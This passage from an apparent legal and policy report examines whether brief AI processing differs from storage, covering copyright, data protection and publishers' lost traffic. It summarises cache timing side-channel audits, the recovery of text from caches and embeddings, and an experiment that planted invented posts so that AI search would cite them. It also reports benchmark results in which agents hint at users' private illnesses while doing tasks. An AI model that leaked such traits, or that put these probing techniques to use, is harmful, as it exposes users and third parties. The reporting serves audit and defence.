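*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent random strings of letters, 5,000 tokens long, from one account, then sent strings that shared the first 95% from another. They compared 250 response times with 250 for entirely new strings, and counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven, unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was among the seven, but only for an embedding model. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared caches only within one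 customer's organisation. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and at least five made changes.

A year later, in November and December 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether one account could detect another's prompts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Accounts that contacted each company directly could not. Accounts could detect each other's prompts when the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers using its own account, so all those customers looked like one to the provider.

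| Provider | Sharing between strangers through OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| Groq | Its usage reports showed cache hits in 100% of the samples that gave a figure |
| Fireworks | Average response time fell from 428 to 386 milliseconds |
| OpenAI | 4.8% of requests reported a cache hit |

The OpenAI figure is weak evidence because Fahey had set the detection threshold at 50%, although random prompts should produce no hits at all. Sharing stopped when customers used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter. OpenRouter acknowledged the report but, according to Fahey, did not respond when invited to view the code.

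Neither study recovered a real person's prompt. A match shows only that someone sent a text with a particular beginning, which the tester has to guess. Someone trying to find the relative's email this way would have to guess everything that came before it in the request, including the user's question. The risk is greater for material that many requests place in the same position, such as a company's standard instructions or a well-known document. More generally, a provider's isolation can work exactly as documented and still fail at the next step in the chain that handles a request.

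### Recovering text from the numbers

Timing tests show whether a cache exists. Other experiments examine what someone could read in it, which matters because both providers treat the cache as something other than the customer's content.

Each entry in a key-value cache corresponds to one word of the prompt, whereas a model's deeper states blend information from many words. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) argues that someone with the cache and the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, could therefore try to rebuild the prompt word for word. An intruder would usually lack a commercial model's weights, but anyone can download those of an open model, and the provider always has both the cache and the weights.

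The blended states offer little more protection. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) worked backwards from the last layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by adjusting a stand-in for the missing text until it produced the same internal states. They concluded that these states are as sensitive as the original text. This result may not carry over to today's much larger models, but there is a theoretical reason to expect something similar. Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost always produce different internal states in standard language models, so in principle the states determine the text. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models.

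A vector index stores an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each passage. An embedding is much smaller than a cache and must lose detail as the passage grows. Still, Morris and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly. From the embedding of a passage of several hundred words, someone might recover the subject, the names and the diagnosis but not the exact wording.

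These results seriously weaken the claim that a key-value cache is not a copy. If the article can be rebuilt from the cache, a publisher can plausibly say that the provider holds the article in another encoding. The provider could still argue that the copy is exempt or fair use, but it would have to make that argument. It could also point out that nobody rebuilds articles from caches in practice. That would help it more in disputing harm than in disputing that the cache is a copy, since a compressed file is a copy even if nobody opens it.

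For embeddings, the answer depends on which law applies. An index of long passages may not preserve enough of the journalist's wording to infringe copyright. Data protection law has a lower threshold, because recovering a name and an illness from the embeddings is enough to make them personal data. This supports the German authorities' decision to treat vector databases as covered by that law.

### What an auditor could check today

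An outside auditor can already examine parts of the chain, with varying success.

| Claim | Available check | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The contract covers this account | The retention setting, which Anthropic shows to its business customers | That every storage system obeys the setting |
| Customers do not share caches | Timing tests and reported cache hits | Models, routes and dates that nobody tested |
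| The server runs the published software | Attestation and a public log | The chip, the people with physical access, and the absence of hidden flaws |
| Logs disappear on time | With inside access, planting a distinctive message and searching for it after the deadline | That the auditor sees every log and backup |
| Outside tools kept nothing | Their terms and certificates | Nearly everything |

Certificates provide some evidence. OpenAI lists several, including SOC 2, for which an independent accountant examines a company's security controls, and a "STAR Level One" listing, which is a self-assessment. An accountant's examination can show that a company has a deletion procedure and that it worked in the cases sampled, but not what happened to a particular email.

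Inside access does not settle the question either. The publishers suing OpenAI have had lawyers, a judge and sworn testimony, but after more than two years they still dispute what OpenAI's logs contain and whether the company could search them.

In the Canadian shopping-centre case, regulators found stored face data. It is much harder to establish that no copy survives anywhere, and the doctor cannot attempt it at all. A data protection authority can demand access to a provider's systems on the doctor's behalf, but it needs a reason to start, and an assistant that kept no copy of the article leaves the same evidence as one with a well-hidden copy.

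## Do the harms depend on how long data or content are kept?

Being unable to verify deletion matters most for harms that require a stored record, such as someone stealing a chat or a provider training a model on it. Other harms happen as soon as a user reads an answer or an agent sends a message, and deleting the source afterwards does not undo them.

### Harms that need a stored record

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. The same mistake would have exposed far less if DeepSeek had deleted each chat after replying. Cadillac Fairview, a Canadian shopping-centre company, left five million face representations on an old server, which could not have happened if the software that created them had discarded them.

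Courts and police can also demand stored records. Some of the ChatGPT conversations that news publishers won access to were nearly three years old. An order to start saving data, like the one against TorrentSpy, covers only data created after it.

Deletion prevents reuse for other purposes only if the provider also deletes what it derived from the text. A provider could delete a conversation about the doctor in the newspaper article and still keep a note that the user is worried about medical negligence. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, a study of how people react to traits that a model infers from their own chats, cites earlier research showing that leakage through such inferences accumulates over repeated interactions. For example, thirty questions about a doctor over a year might reveal an illness that a single question would not.

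These harms depend little on how capable the model is, so older incidents remain a fair guide. The main consumer assistants still save chats by default.

### Visits that publishers lose

A newspaper loses a reader's visit whether the AI provider holds the article for a second or a year. Most of the evidence on lost visits concerns the AI Overviews above Google's search results. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, refused to make the company let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that no publisher had testified, and that Mehta wrote that there could be "no cure without evidence". Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and argues that researchers have since supplied the evidence.

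The best-known figures at the time of Mehta's ruling came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including about 91,000 visits to Google's results pages. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits without an AI Overview and 8% of visits with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits.

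Google told MediaPost that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The first objection has some merit, because Pew did not record the pages its panel saw. Its researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have shown a summary on one date but not the other. Such errors would probably make the difference in clicks look smaller than it was. A more serious problem is that people may click less on the kinds of search that trigger a summary, even when no summary appears. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they made no causal claim.

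Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by randomising what people saw. In early 2026 they paid 1,065 American adults to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for one group and moved the other results up, while a control group saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. On searches that triggered an overview, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown, a drop of 38%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which strongly suggests that the overviews caused the drop.

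Agarwal and Sen later revised the drop to 39.8%. Radsch reports that the effect reversed when they switched the groups. The loss came almost entirely from searches with the overview at the top of the page. Google showed overviews on about 42% of searches, so the averages in the first draft imply that websites lost roughly 16% of their clicks across all searches. That share would grow if Google showed overviews more often. Overviews appeared on only 18% of searches in Pew's data from a year earlier, although the two studies covered different groups of people.

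Google's head of search, Liz Reid, had argued in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that its AI features do not reduce traffic overall. She wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that people were searching more and returning less quickly from the sites they opened. Google published no data that outsiders could check. In their two-week experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches, in the time people spent on the sites they visited, or in how often they left at once. Two weeks may be too short for people to form new habits, so the experiment does not rule out a gradual increase in searching.

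Google's conversational AI Mode seems to reduce clicks further. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, summarises a second randomised experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, with 1,100 participants. The share of searches that led to an outside website fell by 18.8 percentage points for people who could use only AI Mode, and rose by 8.8 points for people whose AI features the researchers removed. According to Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, the AI Mode condition lasted a week, and people in that group also trusted the results less and used rival search engines more often. People who choose AI Mode may behave differently from people assigned to it. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, and many of its members dropped out or installed workarounds.

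Traffic records show a smaller effect than the experiments do. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, before and after Google introduced AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024. English visits fell by about 5% relative to the other languages, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Google disputes this measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). The estimate is compatible with the experiments because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews for only some searches. The data end in December 2024, so they describe an early version of AI Overviews.

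Chatbots send people to websites less often than Google does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. It found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries came with a visit to an outside website. The comparison exaggerates the difference for news, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. The figures also predate much of ChatGPT's growth as a search tool. According to the paper, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

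Some sites gain from AI search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary Reddit communities with adult ones, whose content Google's AI features leave out. Comments and commenters increased after AI Overviews arrived, although AI Mode later removed much of the extra gain for discussions of personal experience. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a website that opted out of those features and estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks. This is one site's estimate, and its ordinary listings may have gained clicks when it opted out.

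Publishers' accounts can overstate AI's role in their traffic losses. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 and that the company cut 21% of its staff. Google introduced AI Overviews only in the last year of that period, so they cannot explain the whole decline.

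Together, the experiments are good evidence that a summary above the links replaces visits to the linked sites. Among the market claims in Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company*, Schrepel lists the premise that chatbot answers may help the press rather than replace it. The experiments cast doubt on that premise, but they tested search pages, and a user who asks a chatbot to explain an article may never have intended to visit the newspaper's site.

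None of these researchers varied how long Google kept the underlying pages, and there is no reason to think that doing so would have changed the number of clicks. Storage matters indirectly, because a stored index lets Google summarise the web quickly and at scale. A rule against lasting indexes might reduce the number of summaries, but it would also affect ordinary search.

### Answers that copy or misreport

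An answer that reproduces three paragraphs of the newspaper's article can replace the article even if the system deletes its working copy immediately. A provider can prevent this by comparing the answer with the source before showing the answer to the user, but it must still have the source at that point.

Measuring how often assistants copy closely requires a large collection of saved answers. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations could be used, but they end in November 2024, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search on 31 October of that year, so they would provide little evidence of how that product handles the articles it retrieves. The publishers' examples in the *Cohere* suit suggest that close copying happens, but publishers choose examples that help their case, so these can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

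There is better evidence on errors. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions included whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. According to the German broadcaster DW, journalists checked about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from an association of broadcasters, gives the main results:

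- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. A missing attribution harms the newspaper more than the doctor, so the 20% figure is the relevant one for people in the news. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for audiences. However, hiding the assistants' names made it harder to favour one product.

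An earlier BBC study found significant problems in more than half of the answers it checked. The EBU notes some improvement but warns against comparing the two results directly. The companies have replaced the models that both studies tested, so the percentages don't measure error rates in late 2026, and the kinds of error are a better guide.

More recent tests examine whether AI assistants will cite planted information. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published posts about it. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 AI search platforms they tested cited the posts. The researchers also paid a vendor $14 to spread an invented research topic across five public sites, and one platform cited a vendor's page within an hour. An invented topic has no competing sources, so a false claim about a well-known politician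 should be harder to plant. A local doctor, about whom the web may contain only one article and a clinic's page, is closer to the invented topic.

Once a user has read that a regulator suspended a doctor, deleting the sources does not help the doctor. Keeping sources for a long time can also cause errors. If the regulator clears the doctor in June, a system that answers from a copy made in March will still report an open investigation, while a system that reads the regulator's page again should report that the doctor was cleared.

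### Private traits inferred from ordinary text

A text can reveal things its author never states. If the relative writes in the email about going to hospital three times a week and avoiding foods high in potassium, a model could infer kidney failure.

Robin Staab and colleagues demonstrated this ability in 2023 by asking language models to infer several hundred Reddit users' traits, such as location, income and sex, from their comments. The best model's first guess was correct about 85% of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to do worse. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools for removing names and places from text are not very effective against such guesses, because a model can work out a city from a landmark.

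Whether deletion helps depends on who makes the inference. If the user asks what might be wrong with the relative, the user knows the answer as soon as it appears. If the provider's software infers the illness to personalise later answers, deleting that inference would prevent most of the harm, but deleting only the email would not.

### Agents that tell the wrong person

Agents send messages, so they can pass private information to someone who should not have it. Researchers usually define this harm using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information flows should follow the norms of their setting. A relative's illness is a normal subject for a family email, but not for a restaurant booking.

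*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which agents worked with private material they had just retrieved. PrivacyLens checks whether an agent reveals a user's job interview to their manager, for example. AgentDAM checks whether an agent adds irrelevant details, such as a date of birth, to an anonymous post. Both look for information the agent states outright.

*InferPriv* also measures hints. Huang and colleagues created ten fictional users, each with a stored memory of everyday facts, and added three records pointing to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A second model read only that exchange and guessed the trait. The researchers counted a leak only if the assistant could have done the task without the sensitive records. They also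 subtracted the correct guesses the second model made when those records were absent.

In one example, the assistant asks the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but the booking agent can guess it from these requests. The table gives the results when the researchers told the models to protect privacy.

| Model | Stated the trait | Trait was among the second model's three guesses |
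|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Without the privacy instruction, Muse-Spark-1.3 stated the trait in 55.2% of cases. The instruction reduced leaks in every model and lowered the share of replies that met all the task's requirements by at most 2.3 percentage points. An assistant can often get what the user needs discreetly, for example by asking whether the room has a refrigerator without giving a reason.

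The figures probably overstate the risk from a single message, because Huang and colleagues drew five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the trait. A hotel clerk is also less likely than a model to guess at a guest's illnesses. But the models were recent when the paper appeared in October 2026, so the results reflect current products much better than the broadcasters' figures do.

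Nobody can withdraw the information once the recipient has it. Deleting it before the task can still help, because the sensitive records in this test came from the assistant's memory. But even without that memory, an assistant booking a hotel could reveal the relative's illness if it had to search the mailbox for the travel dates and found the email about it.

### Requests that harm nobody

Many requests cause none of these harms. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of the searches that would have triggered an overview ended without a click to an outside website even when the extension removed the overview, so publishers lost no visits when overviews answered those searches. Reid gives the example of someone looking up the date of the next full moon. Most files that people ask an assistant to summarise are probably their own, and a summary that only the user reads doesn't expose anyone else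 to a new audience.

Brief reading can also replace more harmful storage. A company that wants to answer questions about local doctors could build a permanent file on each of them, with every complaint the press has published. An assistant that looks up the current article when someone asks doesn't need such a file, and the doctor benefits from a correction as soon as the newspaper publishes it. For the relative, a live search of one mailbox is safer than a provider's index of copied messages, because a thief who breaks into the index gets every message at once.

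This is the best argument for treating transient processing more leniently, but it holds only if the lookup replaces the file. An assistant that reads the article live and then saves the conversation creates a new record about the doctor in the account of everyone who asks. Quick lookups may also lead people to check neighbours, tenants and job applicants they would never have taken the time to research.

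## Which rules could replace or refine the line between stored and transient?

Because deletion prevents only some of the harms, legislators may want a better rule than one based on duration alone. They have four main choices:

- exempt processing that leaves nothing behind
- apply every duty, however brief the processing
- exempt brief processing if the provider meets certain conditions
- ignore duration and regulate the answer or its effects

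### Exempting processing that leaves nothing behind

Supporters of a plain exemption compare the machine to a human reader. Someone who reads an article in a café owes the newspaper nothing, and a passenger who overhears a stranger's diagnosis on a train has no duties under data protection law. They argue that the law should treat a machine the same way if it reads a text, answers a question and keeps no copy.

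Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the privacy version of this argument in a 2005 *Washington Post* article about intelligence agencies. He wrote that a computer does not invade privacy by sifting messages, because it is not sentient, and that the sifting keeps people from reading most of the messages. In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), the law professor James Grimmelmann found that American copyright law had drifted towards a similar position, since courts kept excusing bulk copying when only machines read the copies. He thought this odd because it restricts human readers more than robots.

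Companies have relied on versions of the argument in court, as Google did over its chatbot and Bunnings did over its face scans. BSA, a software industry group, has made a related argument about training, that language models "do not store expressive content for retrieval or reproduction". That is harder to argue for retrieval, where the software loads the article's text. A better practical argument is that an exemption would encourage companies to delete data, leaving less for thieves to steal and courts to demand.

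The comparison with a human reader is of little help in deciding how the law should treat an AI system's answer. A person who memorises an article and recites it to paying customers infringes copyright, even if reading it was lawful. Supporters of the comparison can meet this objection by proposing to exempt only the reading and leave the answer under ordinary law.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Posner's argument assumes that privacy is about who knows something, which is close to the view that Germany's constitutional court abandoned in 2018 for number-plate scanning. An exemption suits a machine that gives its result only to the person who asked for it, but it suits a machine that sorts strangers much less well.

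### Applying every duty, however brief the processing

The case for full duties is that collecting information can be a wrong in itself. Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) treats surveillance as a harm separate from any later disclosure. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), Neil Richards argues that people who feel watched avoid unorthodox reading and ideas, and that watching gives the watcher power over them. Deleting the data does little to prevent either effect if people cannot check that it was deleted.

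This argument is much stronger for cameras in a shopping street than for an assistant that opens one published article, but EU data protection law covers both. The Digital Omnibus amendments would make it easier to establish a legal basis for AI processing, but they would not set a minimum duration below which the law doesn't apply.

In copyright, the European Parliament has asked for something similar. Its non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, calls for rightholders to have "full control" over the use of their work at inference time, including in retrieval, and would allow such use only with their express consent. It does not distinguish between copies by how long they last. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *EFJ welcomes European Parliament's call for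 an EU regulatory framework* (2026). The federation supported it, as did the publishers' associations EMMA, ENPA and NME in *European Press Publishers welcome adoption of EP report on Copyright and GenAI* (2026).

The main objection to requiring consent for every page is that it favours companies that can afford to negotiate. The European Copyright Society fears that a rash ruling in *Like Company* would lead to a licensing economy in which multinationals from outside Europe sell AI as a service, without settling how creators share the revenue. The Parliament's answer is voluntary collective licensing, in which one organisation could be presumed to act for all rightholders unless they chose to negotiate individually. That would reduce the cost of getting permission, but a publisher could still refuse a use that copies none of its expression.

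Full duties to authors can also work against the people an article describes. The Parliament wants AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling, including crawling for retrieval. When an assistant fetches a page only because somebody asked about the doctor, logging the visit also logs the question. Companies could log the page without the user's account, but if few people read that page, the log might still help identify the person who asked.

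### Exempting brief processing on conditions

A conditional exemption would combine limits that already exist separately. The provider would have to use the material for one purpose, delete it promptly, obtain it lawfully, avoid answers that replace the source, and let outsiders verify its claims. The limits on purpose and deletion come from the American exceptions for children's voices and similar data, and those on access and answers come from Advocate General Szpunar's opinion. Apple and Google have built systems that partly meet the condition on outside verification.

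The argument for combining them is that providers would know in advance what they have to do and would benefit from doing it. Others have sought rules of this kind for single uses, including the US Copyright Office for streaming buffers and kidSAFE for children's faces.

Deleting data quickly destroys the evidence needed to check the other conditions, such as the answers a newspaper would need to see. One solution is to make the provider prove that it qualifies. The Parliament proposes something similar for companies that don't meet its transparency rules. Courts would assume that such a company had used protected works for training, inference or retrieval unless it proved otherwise. A provider could use audits and tests of its system's behavior as proof, without keeping every request. These would catch a system that often copies too much, but they wouldn't help the doctor prove that one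 answer was false.

### Japan's rule on minor uses

Japan has had a conditional rule for search and data analysis since 2019. According to Nishimura & Asahi, a Japanese law firm, the country revised its Copyright Act in 2018 without adopting fair use, and instead added broad exceptions for data analysis and minor uses. Article 47-5 contains the exception for minor uses. It lets a service that searches or analyses information by computer show parts of published works alongside its results, on several conditions:

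- The use accompanies the results and goes no further than their purpose requires.
- The use is minor, considering the share of the work, the amount and, for example, the quality of an image.
- The service does not know that the work was made public unlawfully.
- The use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

A second paragraph of the article lets the operator copy works to prepare the service, for instance to build an index. This matters for AI because building a retrieval database may involve reproducing works, as APAA (2024), an association of Asian patent attorneys, notes. The article limits how much the public sees but sets no time limit for the preparatory copy, so it treats a permanent index more generously than the EU's exemption for temporary copies does.

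Another exception, Article 30-4, is broader but fits retrieval badly. It permits uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the ideas or feelings a work expresses. *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright*, from the Australian licensing body Copyright Agency, reports that Japan's guidance lists collecting works as input for retrieval as an example that fails this test. AXIES, a Japanese universities' association for information technology, describes the example more narrowly, as retrieval used to generate works similar to existing ones. Under that description, a system that passes on only facts might still qualify.

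Under the Japanese guidance, Article 47-5 can cover retrieval when the answer contains only a minor part of a work. Neither that guidance nor the code on generative AI and intellectual property that Japan published in August 2026 binds courts, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

Under Article 47-5, an assistant could probably quote one sentence of the newspaper's article beside its answer and a link, but could not retell the whole story in the reporter's words. The statute sets no word limit, so many cases in between are uncertain. Three national newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 over its use of their articles, and disputes like this could show where minor use ends. Article 47-5 does not cover the relative's email, because nobody has published it.

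### Regulating the answer or its effects

The law professor Philipp Hacker supports judging chatbots by their output. In *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), Hacker writes that EU copyright law looks at "the effect of the act, not the method used", so it makes no difference that a chatbot predicts one word at a time. Hacker thinks answers that go beyond a very short extract need a licence, and favours a statutory royalty or levy that could vary with the type of output.

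Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives an economic reason for treating answers separately from training. No one can say what one article contributed to a model trained on billions of works. But when a system retrieves an article to answer a question, the provider can often trace the answer to that article, and each answer is a separate transaction that the parties could price. Paywalls and blocks also give publishers bargaining power at that point. According to the post, most known licensing deals involve this kind of retrieval.

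For personal data, the closest equivalent is contextual integrity, the theory behind the tests of agents' messages. Helen Nissenbaum set it out in a 2004 article and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes a flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or legal compulsion. A flow that breaks the settled norms of its setting is presumed wrong, but a new practice may still be acceptable if it serves the values of that setting better than the old one.

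Duration is not one of the five features, though the terms can include it. The relative sent the email to the user in confidence, and may also expect a mail server to handle it. If the assistant only helps the user understand the email, the recipient is arguably still the user. If the assistant puts the diagnosis into a web search, it has added a recipient whom the relative never chose, however quickly the data is deleted. The main question is whether the provider also counts as a recipient, and it clearly does if it uses the email for its own purposes.

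Contextual integrity is easier to use as a design guide than as a legal test. People have few settled expectations of AI assistants, and companies help shape those expectations by making features standard. Nissenbaum could reply that the older norms for medical and family confidences still apply, whatever software handles the message. A court would still need evidence of what people in a particular setting expect.

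Rules on answers share a more basic weakness, because they apply only once a system gives an answer. If storage time had no legal relevance, a provider could keep the relative's email for ten years as long as no answer misused it. That is tolerable in copyright, where answers cause much of the harm, but not in data protection, where leaks and court orders can expose stored messages that no answer ever used.

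### Proposals to pay for retrieval

No EU or UK rule in force in early December 2026 specifically required AI companies to pay for retrieval. The European Parliament's resolution asked the European Commission to assess whether AI providers that demonstrably divert traffic and revenue from news outlets should compensate them, with particular attention to local and regional media. The Commission replied in the *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it would evaluate whether current law can limit the "adverse substitutive effects" of retrieval. It also promised to explore ways to make licensing easier but did not propose a right to payment.

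The Commission opened a call for evidence on 13 May, according to *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright* by OPI, Greece's copyright organisation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that the Commission plans a legislative package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027.

Germany has suggested the most far-reaching payment so far. In an unpublished response to the Commission, described by the news agency dpa, the German government proposes that providers of generative AI pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work, even if nobody can recognise a particular work in the result. Collecting societies would distribute the money only to rightholders who release their works for training without a separate fee, while other rightholders would continue to negotiate alone.

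Justice minister Stefanie Hubig supports charging at this point on the grounds that EU law governs content generated in the EU, wherever the company trained its model. Cornelißen notes that the collecting societies had proposed similar ideas earlier and would benefit.

This levy fits retrieval poorly. A provider usually knows which pages it used for an answer, so it need not pay a general charge that ignores which pages were used. A newspaper that refuses to let its stories be used for training would apparently receive nothing from the fund, even if AI answers still draw on them. For news, which its response treats separately, the German government asks only for a review of gaps in copyright law and of whether publishers can enforce their existing right. It also warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available.

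Other governments want legislation too. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported one appeal on 17 November, and on 3 December Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries had called for rules obliging AI companies to pay creators. Publishers also want better information about how their work is used. In October, seven of their organisations asked the EU and Canada to act on AI search summaries (Rijo, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*, 2026).

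Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) instead proposes a collective payment tied to training, arguing that individual licensing cannot reach most of the content that models learn from. This is compatible with the Wolters Kluwer post, which favours something like a levy for training and licences for retrieval.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) requires Google to let publishers withhold content from its AI features, but it has not ordered any payment. The law firm Steptoe argues in *The Tiger Awakes* that the lack of payment limits the requirement's practical effect. The CMA had said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding on fair terms for publishers. After Google announced more AI features and agents for its search engine in May, the CMA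 said in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed.

### Four cases under the four rules

The cases in the table differ in who asked for the processing and whom it affects. An assistant summarises the newspaper's openly available article in a few sentences, another searches the user's inbox and reads the relative's email, a camera compares passers-by with a watchlist, and an agent opens ten shops' public pages to find the lowest price. Each system deletes what it read as soon as it finishes.

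| Case | Exempt if nothing remains | Every duty applies | Exempt on conditions | Regulate the answer or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper summary | Free, unless the answer counts as a remnant | Publisher must consent, and the provider owes the doctor data protection duties | Free, if the summary does not replace the article | Free if the test is copied expression, paid for if the test is lost visits |
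| Inbox reading | Free | Health data need a special exception, unless the provider acts only for the user | Free, if nothing reaches outsiders | Free, unless the information reaches someone new |
| Live face matching | Free for everyone who does not match | Operator needs a legal basis and must give notice | Free for everyone who does not match, if the deletion is verifiable | Duties only towards people the system flags |
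| Price comparison | Free, unless the agent keeps old prices | Shops must consent to copying of protected text and pictures | Free, unless the agent gets past a barrier | Free, unless lost visits count |

The plain exemption covers the newspaper summary only if the answer doesn't count as something left behind. If answers do count, the exemption almost never applies, because users keep them. If they don't, the exemption would also cover a word-for-word copy of the article, which nobody who starts from the comparison with a human reader could defend.

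The consent rule has a similar problem, because it would catch a one-sentence answer that contains only news. The Parliament itself wants to protect lawful AI output, including for private use and quotation, and letting publishers veto the reading of their work would prevent some of that output. Rules on output also give different results for this answer. A test of copied expression would allow it, but a test of lost visits would make the provider pay, and experiments with Google's summaries suggest that such short answers do reduce visits to sites.

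Full duties could stop a user's assistant from reading messages in the inbox that the user may lawfully read. They could also stop a cloud service from reading email aloud to a blind person, which few privacy advocates would want. Data protection law can avoid this by treating the provider as the user's processor, as long as the provider does not use the data for its own purposes.

The plain exemption, by contrast, permits too much. An employer could scan its staff's mail for signs of illness, delete every message and keep only a decision not to promote someone. Supporters could count that decision as a remnant, but they would then be regulating the effect of the processing. The conditional exemption needs another limit for private messages, because an answer cannot replace an email the way it replaces an article. A suitable limit would be that the information reaches only people who already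 had it, though the relative would still receive no notice.

Face matching is the hardest case for the conditional exemption. A well-built system has one purpose, films people in a public street, deletes non-matching faces at once and produces nothing that competes with anyone's work, and its operator could let outsiders check its software. It would meet all five conditions, so the rule would exempt a scan of half a million people. Those who modelled the conditions on a child asking a voice assistant about otters would probably not accept that. A sixth condition, that the provider must not use the material to identify the people in it or make decisions about them, would exclude the scan.

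A rule based only on effects would protect the people whom the system flags, correctly or wrongly, and ignore everyone else. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would also protect everyone else, because people in a shopping street expect others to see them but not to check their identity against a list. The two approaches therefore give the same result for the hotel clerk who learns of a guest's illness but different results for the camera.

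Two of the rules could restrict even the price comparison, which seems harmless. Shops' pages contain photographs and descriptions that copyright may protect, so a general requirement of consent would let an expensive shop keep itself out of comparisons. The Parliament wrote its resolution mainly with the press in mind, but the consent rule covers protected content generally. A test of lost visits would be even stranger if it applied to every website, because the agent's provider would have to compensate shops that lost customers to cheaper ones. The Parliament avoids this by limiting compensation to news media.

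Even the plain exemption has odd results for prices. An agent that stores last month's prices can show that a "sale" is no bargain, but it loses the exemption because it stores them, while the camera that scans a crowd and keeps no record stays exempt. Under the conditional rule, the agent could keep the prices, which are facts, if the duty to delete covered only the shops' protected pages. Shops that merely ask bots to stay away would still object that the agent's access was unlawful, and the Ninth Circuit's narrow ruling on Amazon and Perplexity leaves much of that question open.
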